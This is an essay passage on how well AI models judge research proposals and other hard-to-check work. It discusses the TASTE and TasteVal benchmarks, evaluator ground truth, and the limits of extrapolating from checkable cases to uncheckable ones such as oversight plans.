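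Some of the failures seem to come from the models judging how well a proposal answered a question instead of whether the research was worth doing. Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in response to questions, and the instructions told evaluators not to focus on how well they answered them. Even so, 42% of the models' explanations relied on this when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions right. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question right, where guessing would get half. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points. These numbers are small, but they fit this explanation.

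Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Readers of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss their ratings and the models could not. Without that discussion, the researchers' agreement was no better than chance. One author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had also used very little of their ability, so neither side had given a considered opinion. Both objections weaken the claim that people have better judgement than models. They matter less to a developer who wants to know whether today's models can stand in for careful researchers, since a model near chance can't.

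Models do much better when the results of research judgement can be measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI development, which a separate coding agent then ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computation, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The contrast is only suggestive, because designing experiments for a fixed goal is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and the two benchmarks tested different models. But it fits Bowkis and colleagues' concern that success on scored tasks may not carry over to work that has no score.

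A model that reached 77% on TASTE would agree with these researchers about as well as they agree with one another, but it could still be wrong about which research is worth doing. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Later experiments could settle some of the disputed expectations. Where all the researchers share a mistaken expectation, a model will score higher on the benchmark if its judgments reflect the same mistake.

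### Where the answers come from

Each of these tests compares an evaluator's judgments with those of another authority. RewardBench 2 counted an answer to a factual question as accurate if two language models independently rated it accurate. People checked a sample of these ratings. Lai and colleagues relied on Gemini 3 Pro, and Baig and colleagues relied on ten researchers. The authority can be tested in the same way, but this requires another source of right answers.

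Sometimes this regress ends at a fact that can be checked directly. A program can check whether an answer contains the letter "u", a tester who deletes the line for 29 February knows what fault that introduced, and a prediction can be compared with what happens. But people want evaluators mainly for cases where they can't plant the fault, check the answer or wait for the outcome. For those cases a tester can only argue by analogy. If the evaluator judges well where somebody knows the answer, and the unknown cases are similar enough, it will probably judge well there too.

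Testers can examine part of the analogy by holding back the hardest cases they can still check, as the easy-to-hard studies do. The judges that Singh and colleagues tested lost accuracy when they moved from older models' solutions to newer ones, a fairly short step in which the kind of problem and the standard of correctness stayed the same. The step from school mathematics or date functions to a safety plan is much longer. In the discussion of TASTE, the author who answered objections was unsure how well progress on one hard-to-check benchmark carries over to others, and suspected that models would already be much stronger if it carried over easily.

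A larger and more varied set of tests strengthens the analogy between cases people can check and cases they can't, provided that the evaluator can't tell which are which. Suppose an evaluator has caught every fault that people planted in date functions, payroll systems and experimental designs, and developers now ask it whether a plan for overseeing a more capable model is sound. They can test the evaluator by planting a fault in the plan, but only a fault that they already know how to recognize.
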